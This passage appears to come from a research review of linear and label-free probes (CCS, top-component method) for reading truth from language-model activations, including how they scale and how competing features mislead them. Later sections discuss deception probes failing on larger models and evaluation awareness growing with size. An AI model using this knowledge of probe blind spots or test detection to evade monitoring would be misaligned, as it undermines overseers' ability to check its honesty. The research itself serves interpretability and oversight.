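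CCS was given city statements paired with their negations, and "larger than" statements paired with "smaller than" ones. This pairing supplied the information that exactly one statement in each pair is true, while the labelled probes were given a true or false label for each statement.

All three kinds of probe transferred better on larger models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means was less accurate than CCS and logistic regression, but on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models the three performed about equally well. On those two larger models, every kind of probe scored above 95 per cent on the Spanish translations when fitted only on number comparisons. The recovered share for CCS in this test was therefore above 90 per cent, since a supervised ceiling cannot exceed 100 per cent.

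That is far better than the near-chance results Levinstein and Herrmann got with CCS on LLaMA 30B, which is between these two models in size. Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers, whereas Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer and the cleaner statements probably explain more of the difference than model size does.

Fitting probes on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer. For probes fitted on the city statements, most of the gain came on negated Spanish statements, as one would expect if the negations stop the probe from relying on association. However, Marks commented that on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negations usually made transfer to plain statements a bit worse. CCS on negation pairs can't avoid this possible drawback, because it needs both versions of each statement.

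The forum post provides an independent check at one size, using about 1,500 linear probes on the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter model. The probes cover eight methods (including CCS and LAT), 18 datasets and 10 layers. From layer 13 onwards, 36 per cent of them recovered more than 80 per cent of the accuracy available from probes fitted directly on the target dataset. The best one, a difference-in-means probe, recovered 92.8 per cent on average. These figures overstate the probes' performance because they compare raw accuracy rather than accuracy above chance. On a dataset where the best directly fitted probe scores 62.5 per cent, coin flips would recover 80 per cent of that accuracy. The results are at least as consistent with a set of overlapping truth directions as with a single one.

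### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can classify statements well using a direction that doesn't affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark tested whether each probe's direction affected the output by moving activations along it while the model labelled Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE". They scaled each shift so that the probe would score the average false statement, once shifted, the same as the average true one.

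Write $D$ for the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements, and $D^*$ for the same quantity after the step. For false statements, the effect is

$$\frac{D^*_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the step changed nothing. At 1, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose $D$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the step raises the second figure to −0.3. The effect is then 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31. Marks and Tegmark ran the test on the two larger models, in both directions:

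| Fitted on | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
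| | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The contrast between model sizes is clearest for the CCS probe fitted on number comparisons. On the 13-billion-parameter model, it classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly, yet moving activations along its direction hardly changed the model's answers. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the same procedure fully reversed the answers to true statements and had more than half the maximum effect on false ones. Logistic regression improved by about as much, so the change probably comes from the models rather than from CCS.

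The false-to-true results are weaker evidence than they look. A difference-in-means direction fitted on likely and unlikely text, which has nothing to do with facts, had an effect of 0.70 on the 13-billion model and 0.68 on the 70-billion one. Truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish dataset, so making a statement more probable may be enough to change the answer. In the true-to-false test on the 70-billion model, directions fitted on likely text reached at most 0.46, compared with 1.02 for CCS. The choice of dataset also complicates comparison between the two sizes, because the intervention used only Spanish statements, and the swapping experiment found that the 70-billion model gathers information at the full stop for city statements but not for Spanish ones.

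### Negation in newer models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, extended the test to Llama 3.1, using only labelled probes. They fitted four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. Both versions rely on the same facts, so if a probe works on the plain statements but fails on the negated ones, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

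| | Topics passed, base model | Topics passed, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Within each generation the larger models did better, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark. But Llama-3.1-8B passed four more topics than Llama-2-7B, though it is only slightly larger. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. Bao and colleagues therefore link the shared direction to a model's general capability, which they measure with standard benchmarks. Size is one source of capability, and the newer models' training is evidently another.

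An AUROC just above 0.5 is easy to reach by chance. If the directions for plain and negated statements were unrelated, each topic would have about an even chance of passing, and a model would pass on at least four of the six topics about a third of the time. Four passes are weak evidence of a shared direction unless the scores are well above 0.5. The order of the models is stronger evidence than any single model's count.

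The failures of Llama-2-7B are informative for the same reason. If the directions were unrelated and the topics independent, all six would fail only once in 64 cases. A reversed direction is a more likely explanation than no direction, as in the calculation where association is stronger than truth. Schouten and Bloem's success with the top-component method on city statements in the same model supports this reading, because contrast pairs can cancel the competing feature. Bao and colleagues' probes used only plain statements, so they could not separate that feature from truth.

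Bao and colleagues also trained probes on plain and negated statements together and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes beat chance on both forms, though they did noticeably better with "and" on three topics. Across the eight models, accuracy again rose with capability. By contrast, in the provisional results on Llama 2 70B, CCS transferred poorly between simple and compound sentences. The two studies used different sentences, but good transfer with labelled probes doesn't guarantee good transfer without labels.

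The labelled probes fitted on statements also worked on questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, probes fitted on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes fitted on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, 55.3 per cent of the answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B were correct, compared with 64.1 per cent of the answers that the probe accepted, which were 80 per cent of the total. Simple statements may therefore be good data for fitting label-free probes too, since truth is more salient in them than in exam questions.

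### True, or commonly believed?

Marks and Tegmark base their trend with model size on three models from one family, and they acknowledge that it might not hold elsewhere. Bao and colleagues add a second generation of Llama and one Mistral model, but no model above 70 billion parameters.

The choice of statements is a more serious limitation for label-free probes. Nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees on which country a city is in, so a direction for "commonly believed" or "easy to verify" would pass the same tests as a direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark make this point too, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between accepted belief and fact. Burns and colleagues wanted label-free probes for cases where human raters are wrong, but these datasets exclude such cases by design.

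TruthfulQA comes closer because it includes popular misconceptions. The forum post reports that 94.6 per cent of the probes that generalised well captured more than the likelihood of the text, but it expresses doubt that TruthfulQA can separate truth from what people think. Some of TruthfulQA's answers are also debatable or can go out of date, such as the one about which countries work longer hours than Mexico.

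Truth also stands out more in these statements than it would in ordinary text because they are so simple. Marks and Tegmark restricted the number comparisons to values between 51 and 99 because, when the numbers went down to one, the top components in the plots mostly reflected how large the numbers were.

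## How much more readable is truth in larger models when labels are available?

With enough labels, truth is much easier to read from a larger model. In the widest comparison so far, Wu and Wei fitted probes on up to a million labelled statements. Their probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion.

The accuracy of a labelled linear probe is a rough upper limit for label-free probes on the same activations. CCS and the top-component method look for the same kind of direction without the answers, so they are unlikely to beat the labelled probe except by luck or when labels are scarce. A label-free probe has almost no signal to find when the labelled probe is close to chance, and it may fail even when the labelled probe does well.

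### Statements that differ only in the answer

Wu and Wei wanted a harder test than Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, so they took facts from Wikidata5M, a large public collection, and sampled subjects from every level of fame. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". The false version replaces the branch with "United States Marine Corps", which is correct for another person. The dataset has about 1.15 million statements covering 37 relations, such as birthplace, spouse and political party.

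Since the two statements in each pair differ only in the answer, a probe can't tell them apart by topic, sentence form or how famous the subject is. Many publicly available safety datasets lack this protection. On 14 of them, a classifier that used only which words and two-word phrases occur reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

Wu and Wei also tested the probes on whole relations that they had kept out of the training data. This shows whether a probe's direction carries over from one kind of fact to another, as Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests do.

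Some pairs still contain clues to the correct answer. One test pair gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as either "Gen'ichi" or "Angelo", so the spelling alone is enough to identify the right one. A classifier that used such clues reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, and Wu and Wei left that relation in the test set. Another pair gives the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* as Hindi or Korean. Someone who has never heard of the film could guess correctly, and a larger model is probably better at such guesses.

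Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score means little unless we know how much of it simple features of the input could produce. Garg subtracts that baseline from the score and divides the result by the gap between the baseline and the best score that the full input allows. If we apply this to AUROC, a probe scoring 0.90 on given names covers 80 per cent of the distance from chance (0.50) to a perfect score, but only a third of the distance from a baseline of 0.85.

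### How the error falls with size

Wu and Wei tested 20 base models from five families, training two kinds of probe on ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on the vector from one layer at the end of the prompt. CC++ scores every token using every layer and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CC++ has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many as the last-token probe.

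With a million labels, the CC++ errors for the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line when both error and size are plotted on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

$$\log E = \log A - \alpha \log N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The smallest and largest models, whose exact sizes are 0.49 and 72.7 billion, already give a rough slope:

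$$\alpha \approx \frac{\ln 0.18 - \ln 0.056}{\ln 72.7 - \ln 0.49} = \frac{1.17}{5.00} \approx 0.23$$

A least-squares fit to all seven gives $\alpha = 0.22$ and $A = 0.15$, where $A$ is the fitted error for a 1-billion-parameter model. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86. Halving the error takes a model roughly 24 times as large. Every model is within 0.012 of the line.

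The other families also follow power laws, but with different slopes. The table shows the factor by which each doubling of model size multiplies the error on the truth statements.

| Family | Models | CC++ | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, up to 9B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 | 4, up to 31B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, up to 72B | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
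| Ministral 3 | 3, up to 14B | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The last two rows are less reliable. Wu and Wei refitted the CC++ line on every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models to see how much the slope depends on which sizes are available. Pairs gave factors from 0.67 to 1.06, so in one pair the larger model had the higher error. Runs of three gave 0.82 to 0.93, and runs of four gave 0.84 to 0.89. OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 may therefore look different from Qwen2.5 only because they come in so few sizes. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are steeper than any from Qwen2.5 over similar ranges, so they probably reflect real differences between families.

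In the pair with the reversed order, a probe trained with a million labels did worse on the larger of two neighbouring models. A drop in label-free results from one model size to the next therefore needn't be caused by the label-free method.

For label-free probes, the last-token results are the more relevant upper limit, because CCS and the top-component method also use a single vector. With a million labels, CC++ led the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. The single-vector limit rises with model size, from an AUROC of about 0.74 to about 0.94. A good deal of the small model's usable information about truth is spread over other layers and tokens, which most label-free probes don't use, but one vector in the large models contains nearly all that CC++ could extract.

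A linear probe performs about as well as a small neural network. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear last-token probe with a small neural network on 13 base models, the average AUROC with a million labels changed by no more than 0.004. If the activations at that token hold more information about truth, it isn't in a form that a small network can easily use.

### How many labels a probe needs

Larger models also need fewer labels. Wu and Wei describe the error with $D$ labels as the lowest error the model allows, plus whatever part of the distance from chance the probe has yet to cover:

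$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The constant $B$ is about 3,400 for CC++ on Qwen2.5. The fraction equals one half when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$, so under this law a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway from chance to its own lowest error. Wu and Wei got the square root by fitting each model's halfway point separately. The table gives those halfway points and the number of labels at which the CC++ error first reached 0.20.

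| Qwen2.5 model | Halfway, CC++ | Halfway, last-token probe | Error of 0.20, CC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,200 | 1,800 | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 2,000 | 400 | 11,000 |
| 3B | 980 | 130 | 3,100 |
| 7B | 2,100 | 99 | 6,200 |
| 14B | 850 | 65 | 2,100 |
| 32B | 1,400 | 63 | 4,700 |
| 72B | 240 | 15 | 480 |

The last column shows a 650-fold difference between the smallest and largest models, but this exaggerates the trend because an error of 0.20 is close to the best the smallest model can do, and the final stretch of a learning curve is always slow. The halfway points, which are relative to each model's own limit, still differ 34-fold for CC++.

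The law misses much of this variation. With a single $B$, it puts the halfway points at about 4,900 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest, only a 12-fold difference. It also can't reproduce the result for the 7-billion-parameter model, on which CC++ needed about twice as many labels as on the 3-billion-parameter one.

The figure of 15 labels for the last-token probe is extrapolated from the fitted curve, since no probe was trained on fewer than 32. The measurements with 32 labels also suggest that this probe needs few labels. On the 72-billion-parameter model, it led CC++ by 0.28 AUROC. CC++ was still near chance, so the last-token probe must have scored nearly 0.8, even though it had 8,192 weights to fit from 32 examples.

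The last-token probe needs far fewer labels on the largest model than on the smallest, even though it has nine times as many weights there and would normally be expected to need more. This suggests that as models get larger, the gap between true and false statements grows relative to the other variation in the activations. A label-free method needs something close to this, but not identical.

### Why the label law can't predict a label-free probe

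By construction, the fraction in the label law is 1 when $D = 0$, so the error is 0.5 for a model of any size. Without labels, a labelled probe has no basis for preferring one direction to another. A label-free probe chooses its direction by variance or consistency, and the formula has no term for either of these or for the number of unlabelled statements.

Even when a few labels are enough to find truth, an unsupervised method can fail to find it. Suppose that true statements lie at $+a$ along one direction and false ones at $-a$, and that an unrelated feature varies along another direction with a standard deviation of $3a$. The unrelated feature has nine times the variance, so the first principal component of single statements follows it and classifies at chance, however many statements are used. The unrelated feature also affects a difference-in-means probe, because the true and false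 examples in a small sample will differ in it by accident, but this error shrinks as labels are added. If the probe is scaled so that its truth component is $a$, the error is typically about $0.3a$ with 100 labels and $0.03a$ with 10,000.

A labelled probe can find truth once it stands out from accidental differences, but PCA's top component captures truth only if truth has more variance than every other feature. A larger model could make truth more prominent but make another feature even more prominent. The labelled probe would then need fewer labels, while PCA would still find the wrong feature.

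Researchers could test this on Wu and Wei's own statements by shuffling the order within each pair and using the results as contrast pairs. This would be a hard test. Normalisation removes most of the fixed difference between "Yes" and "No", but here the difference between the two answers changes from pair to pair (one pair has the Army and the Marine Corps, another has Hindi and Korean), so the top component could capture that difference instead of truth.

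### How well the laws predict the next model

Wu and Wei tested the size law by fitting it on the smallest models of a family and predicting the error for the next size up. They made 72 predictions, covering both probe designs and six tasks, including truth, in the three families with at least four sizes. The predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 per cent.

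A tolerance of 0.02 is generous for large models, since it is more than a third of the CC++ error on the 72-billion-parameter model. Neighbouring models also differ so little that repeating the last model's error is a decent guess. Wu and Wei therefore used relative error to compare the size law with repetition. The law came within 25 per cent of the measured value in 72 per cent of cases, and repetition did so in 49 per cent. The law's advantage is clearer when predicting models much larger than those it was fitted on. When they fitted it on the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, both methods were within 0.02 in 64 per cent of cases at 7 billion parameters, but at 72 billion the law was within 0.02 in 73 per cent of cases and repetition in 18 per cent.

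The label law is less reliable. When predicting whole learning curves for the next model size up, only 47 per cent of its predictions were within 0.02. I would trust the claim that larger models need fewer labels, but not an estimate of how many labels an unprobed model needs. It is also unclear whether the size law holds beyond 72 billion parameters. The error also falls with further pretraining and, in most of the models tested, with instruction tuning.

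Probes for deception, a related but different target, show that the trend with size can depend on the training data. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that labelled probes were at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy above 7 billion. But in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the probes' robustness score rose from 0.652 at 1 billion parameters to 0.759 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.485 at 27 billion. Training on a wider range of writing styles restored the probes on the 27-billion model, which suggests that the original probes relied on narrow stylistic cues. So a labelled probe can get worse as models grow, even though the larger model still carries a usable signal.

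### More facts, or facts that are easier to read?

Some of the gain in Wu and Wei's results must come from larger models knowing more. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured factual recall in 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that recall rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Wu and Wei's facts come from Wikidata and include obscure subjects, so even their largest model is probably missing many of them.

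Knowledge could in principle explain the whole fall in error. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the facts. The probe gives known true statements the highest scores and known false ones the lowest, and every other statement gets a random score in between. A true and a false statement then end up in the wrong order only if the model knows neither, and in half of those cases:

$$E = \frac{(1-k)^2}{2}$$

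An error of 0.18 corresponds to $k = 0.40$ and an error of 0.056 to $k = 0.67$. So if the share of known facts rose from 40 to 67 per cent, the error would fall as Wu and Wei measured, even if truth became no easier to read. Neither share is implausible, especially if good guesses count as knowledge.

A second dataset in the same study partly controls for this. It tests for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. In each example, the user makes a claim, the assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. Wu and Wei built the dataset from the truth pairs in which the instruction-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model classified both statements correctly, about one pair in eight. If larger models did better only because they had learned more facts, the probe's error should hardly fall here, because even the smallest model has supposedly learned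 these. But the error fell faster than it did for the plain statements, with each doubling of model size multiplying it by 0.75 rather than 0.86.

The control is imperfect. The smallest model must have passed some pairs by luck, and the larger models could still gain from knowing more about those pairs. The conversations are also harder to follow than plain statements. In one of the ten formats, the user says that the answer is not a certain value, which reverses the label, and the truth directions of small models often fail on negation. Fitting probes on plain statements about the same selected facts would be a cleaner test.

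Another part of the gain may come from better transfer between kinds of fact. Marks and Tegmark point out that we would expect larger models to label statements better, but it isn't obvious why probes fitted on them also generalise better. The error Wu and Wei measure reflects both labelling and generalisation, because every test statement belongs to a relation missing from the training data.

The strongest sign that truth itself becomes easier to read in larger models is that probes need fewer labels. A label on a fact that the model doesn't know doesn't help the probe find the truth direction. If the model knows a share $k$ of the facts, the average gap between true and false activations shrinks to $k$ times its full size, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly as $1/k^2$. Raising the share of known facts from 40 to 67 per cent would therefore cut the number of labels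 needed by a factor of 2.8. The measured halfway point fell 34-fold for CC++ and about 120-fold for the last-token probe. The calculation is crude, but the difference is so large that extra knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

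## Do other features become as prominent as truth in larger models?

A stated opinion or a political slant can be more prominent than truth in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and label-free probes then find that feature instead of truth. Nobody seems to have shown that such features become more prominent relative to truth as models grow. The main evidence for a size effect is a disagreement between two studies that used different models, and most studies that compare sizes use probes trained on labelled data.

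### A model with two features

An invented example puts numbers on the earlier point that a competing feature could outgrow truth in a larger model. Take a contrast pair and subtract the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. Suppose the difference $d$ contains only truth, one competing feature and noise:

$$d = a\,t\,u + b\,s\,w + \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. $t$ is +1 if the "Yes" version is true and −1 if it is false. $s$ is +1 or −1 for the competing feature, for instance whether "Yes" agrees with somebody's opinion, and is unrelated to $t$. Each is +1 half of the time. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two features relative to the noise.

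A probe trained with enough labels finds $u$ and makes a mistake only when the noise along $u$ outweighs $a$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The top-component method uses only the variances, which are $1 + a^2$ along truth, $1 + b^2$ along the competing feature and 1 in every other direction. It finds truth if $a$ is larger than $b$, but if $b$ is larger, it sorts the pairs by the competing feature and gets half of them right.

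| | $a$ | $b$ | Labelled probe | Top-component method | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1 | 0.8 | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| Larger model | 2 | 2.5 | 98% | 50% | 0% |

Truth is twice as strong in the larger model, but the competing feature is about three times as strong. The top-component method now predicts the competing feature with 99 per cent accuracy. Someone without labels would see two well-separated groups of pairs and no sign that the method had found the wrong feature.

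If both features had doubled in strength, the top-component method would also have reached 98 per cent. Competing features therefore reduce accuracy only if they grow faster than truth. Wu and Wei's labelled-probe errors on Qwen2.5 would roughly correspond to the strength of truth, $a$, rising from about 0.65 in the smallest model to 1.12 in the largest. There seems to be no matching series for $b$, the strength of the competing feature. Schouten and Bloem have recast CCS as an eigenproblem with interpretable eigenvalues, which might provide one.

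Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, trace CCS's preference for high-variance directions to both of its losses. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the positions of the two normalised activations along some direction. Their means are zero, so the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when a probe can be confident. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which also lowers the consistency loss. With two strong features, CCS can find either one, depending on its starting weights, so 50 runs on the same activations may split into two groups.

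### How a shared sentence survives the subtraction

It is not obvious why an opinion in the prompt should affect these probes. If both versions of a review contain the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive", subtracting one version's activation from the other's should cancel that sentence's effect.

Properties other than truth can also satisfy CCS's losses, so the losses don't stop a probe from learning those properties instead. To test whether this misleads probes on real activations, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Each review had two versions, one with "positive" and one with "negative" before the same random word. On Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, label-free probes then classified the reviews at chance. The top-component method sorted them by the random word instead.

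Laurito and colleagues explain this by interactions between features. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" version exceeds the "negative" version by 5 when "Banana" follows, but only by 1 when "Shed" follows. The average gap is 3, and normalisation subtracts it from every pair. That leaves +2 for the Banana pairs and −2 for the Shed pairs, so this direction now separates the pairs perfectly by their random word.

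Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalisation, follows from this explanation. They average the two activations in each pair and group the pairs by these averages. Averaging should cancel truth but keep whatever the two versions share. They then normalise each group separately. In the example, this subtracts the average gap from each group, 5 for the Banana pairs and 1 for the Shed pairs, which removes the random word's effect entirely.

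On Mistral-7B, with similar random words, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of the top-component method from 51 to 81 per cent and that of CCS from 53 to 77. A labelled probe reached 94 per cent, so the share of its above-chance accuracy that was recovered rose from 2 to 70 per cent for the top-component method and from 7 to 61 per cent for CCS. Truth was in the activations throughout, but a stronger feature hid it from the unsupervised methods. The experiment also shows that a crude feature can be more prominent than truth in a model with far fewer than 70 billion parameters.

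### Alice's opinion in Chinchilla and Mistral

Both groups also ran two tests with a character called Alice. In one, the prompt describes her as an expert and gives her opinion of the film review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. In the other, her opinion is only implied. The prompt shows her sorting texts by topic, and she answers correctly except when the right answer is "company", because she dislikes capitalism. The probes then classify new texts, half of them about companies. A probe that tracks Alice's answers instead of the right ones gets the company texts wrong.

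| Model | Stated opinion | Implied opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70B | Probes track Alice after one mention | Almost half of the CCS probes track Alice; the top-component method stays accurate |
| T5, 11B | Probes track Alice after one mention | CCS mostly separates companies from other topics |
| T5-FLAN-XXL, 11B | Probes track Alice after several repetitions | Probes stay accurate |
| Mistral, 7B | Few CCS probes track Alice, but most are near chance on the reviews | No CCS probe tracks Alice; the top-component method stays accurate |

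Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason no CCS probe on Mistral tracked the implied opinion. They suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't represent Alice's bias as cleanly as it represents the right answer. They offer this explanation only for the implied opinion.

Truth's relative prominence differs less between Chinchilla and Mistral than the number of misled CCS probes suggests. The top-component method recovered the right answers on both models, so truth was stronger than Alice's opinion in both. In the two-feature model, $b$ may have been closer to $a$ in Chinchilla without exceeding it, which would have made CCS more likely to settle on the wrong feature.

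Mistral can also pick up Alice's bias. When Laurito and colleagues had the model complete her answers, its accuracy on company texts fell from 96 per cent with an unbiased Alice to 39 per cent with the biased one. For Llama-3-8B it fell from 97 to 17 per cent, so the model usually gave Alice's wrong answer. Accuracy on the other topics fell too, so some of the decline is probably due to confusion. Even so, small models represent the bias well enough for it to affect their answers, although it was not prominent at the layer the probes used.

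Training is another possible explanation. T5-FLAN-XXL is the same size as the 11-billion-parameter T5 but has been instruction-tuned. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the probes on T5, while Farquhar and colleagues used five on T5-FLAN-XXL. They suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. Chinchilla and Mistral also differ in developer and training data, which could matter as much as their tenfold difference in size.

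The procedures also differed. Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla (relative depth 0.38), and Laurito and colleagues used layer 24 of 32 in Mistral (0.75). Other layers of Chinchilla often gave similar results, so the choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Farquhar and colleagues also changed CCS's confidence loss to treat probabilities near 0 and 1 alike, whereas Laurito and colleagues report the original loss. This change matters because only CCS behaved differently on the two models.

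The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on an unsupervised probe's accuracy, even when the model stays the same. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral on true and false claims, many of them chosen to catch common misconceptions. One prompt asked whether the answer was true. Another first told the model to interpret each claim literally and not to fall for myths. The top-component method scored 66 per cent with the plain prompt and 79 per cent with the longer one. A labelled probe scored 81 per cent with both, so the added instruction raised the recovered share from 52 to 94 per cent. Cluster normalisation made no difference in this test.

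Neither group ran the same prompts on small and large models from one family, which would be a proper test of the size explanation.

### Will larger models represent more opinions?

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more capable models. Text on the internet comes from people with different politics, cultures and superstitions, and a model that represents what each group believes can predict that text better. A group's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency requirements wouldn't exclude them. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, has argued that few features would resemble truth in this way, so one could list them all and identify which is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few.

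This argument is about how many competing features a large model has, but the top-component method depends on whether any one of them is stronger than truth. A model could represent thousands of opinions weakly and still have truth as its top component. More features give more chances for one to exceed truth in a particular dataset, but the argument doesn't show how often that happens.

The probes also may not have found Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same results would appear if the feature only represented whether two words in the prompt match, such as "positive" in Alice's opinion and "positive" at the end. Matching words is much simpler than simulating a person's beliefs, and there is less reason to expect a word-matching feature to become more prominent in larger models.

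Some evidence suggests the opposite. The label-free probes of Maiya and colleagues began to work at an earlier layer in larger models, which would be expected if the wanted feature became more prominent relative to others. But they prompted the models directly for the judgement, without planting an opinion in the prompt. On LLMBar, a test set for automated judges, both label-free and labelled probes on Llama 3.1 70B did worse on the adversarial subsets, though they held up better than prompting.

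### Political slant and toxicity

Random words and a fictional Alice are artificial, but in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for competing features that could occur in real data. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and compared methods including CCS, the top-component method and several ways of prompting the model.

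One dataset consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the stance labels better. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components, which offers some support for looking beyond the top component.

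Comments from news sites gave a similar result with two features unrelated to factual truth. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the label-free probes' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as they matched the explicitness labels.

Canavan and colleagues attribute both results to political stance and toxicity being more salient than truth. For the political statements, gaps in the model's knowledge could have the same effect. Checking a politician's claim often takes specific facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may lack. In that case $a$ would be small, and even a modest competing feature would be more prominent than truth. A larger model would know more of those facts, so truth might become more prominent than political stance as models grow. Canavan and colleagues did not run this test on a larger model.

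They also planted features in arithmetic problems where the task was to pick the correct solution from two. In one version, they added a professor's answer to the prompt, matching one of the solutions at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably reduce the effect of the professor's answer, so its success on Mistral may not carry over to other tasks.

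A feature's prominence depends on the data as well as the model. In the two-feature model, let $p$ be the share of pairs in which "Yes" is true. The standard deviation along truth is then

$$2a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This equals $a$ when half of the "Yes" versions are true, but only $0.2a$ when 99 per cent are. In the second case, with $a = 2$, any competing feature stronger than 0.4 would replace truth as the top component. A labelled probe's direction would still separate true from false as well as before.

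To test unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which download and run malware. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on either the 8- or the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A probe fitted on labelled "larger than" statements reached 0.67 on the smaller model and 0.87 on the larger one, so the larger model contained a usable signal that the label-free methods missed.

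However, CCS and the top-component method did at least as well on arithmetic solutions that were all wrong as on balanced data, even though the formula predicts that truth would vanish from the differences in that case. When all the solutions were correct, both methods did significantly worse, as predicted.

Large models can also have competing features that nobody planted. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no right answer and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. CCS separated the statements by source dataset. Canavan and colleagues admit that this distinction is unrealistically easy, but a dataset assembled from several sources could well contain a subtler one.

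Model size can't help if the property being sought is not salient to the model at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a deliberately impossible task in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The paper's method, which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, did no better than guessing on Llama 70B. The model was asked only which poem was better, and nothing in the prompt or its training would make "mentions the sun" the obvious meaning of "better".

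### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is one of the few possible competing features that researchers have measured across many model sizes. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used labelled probes on 15 instruction-tuned models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used the average difference between activations on test-like and ordinary prompts as a direction, and scored 400 new prompts along it. They concluded that evaluation awareness becomes easier to read as models grow, following a power law.

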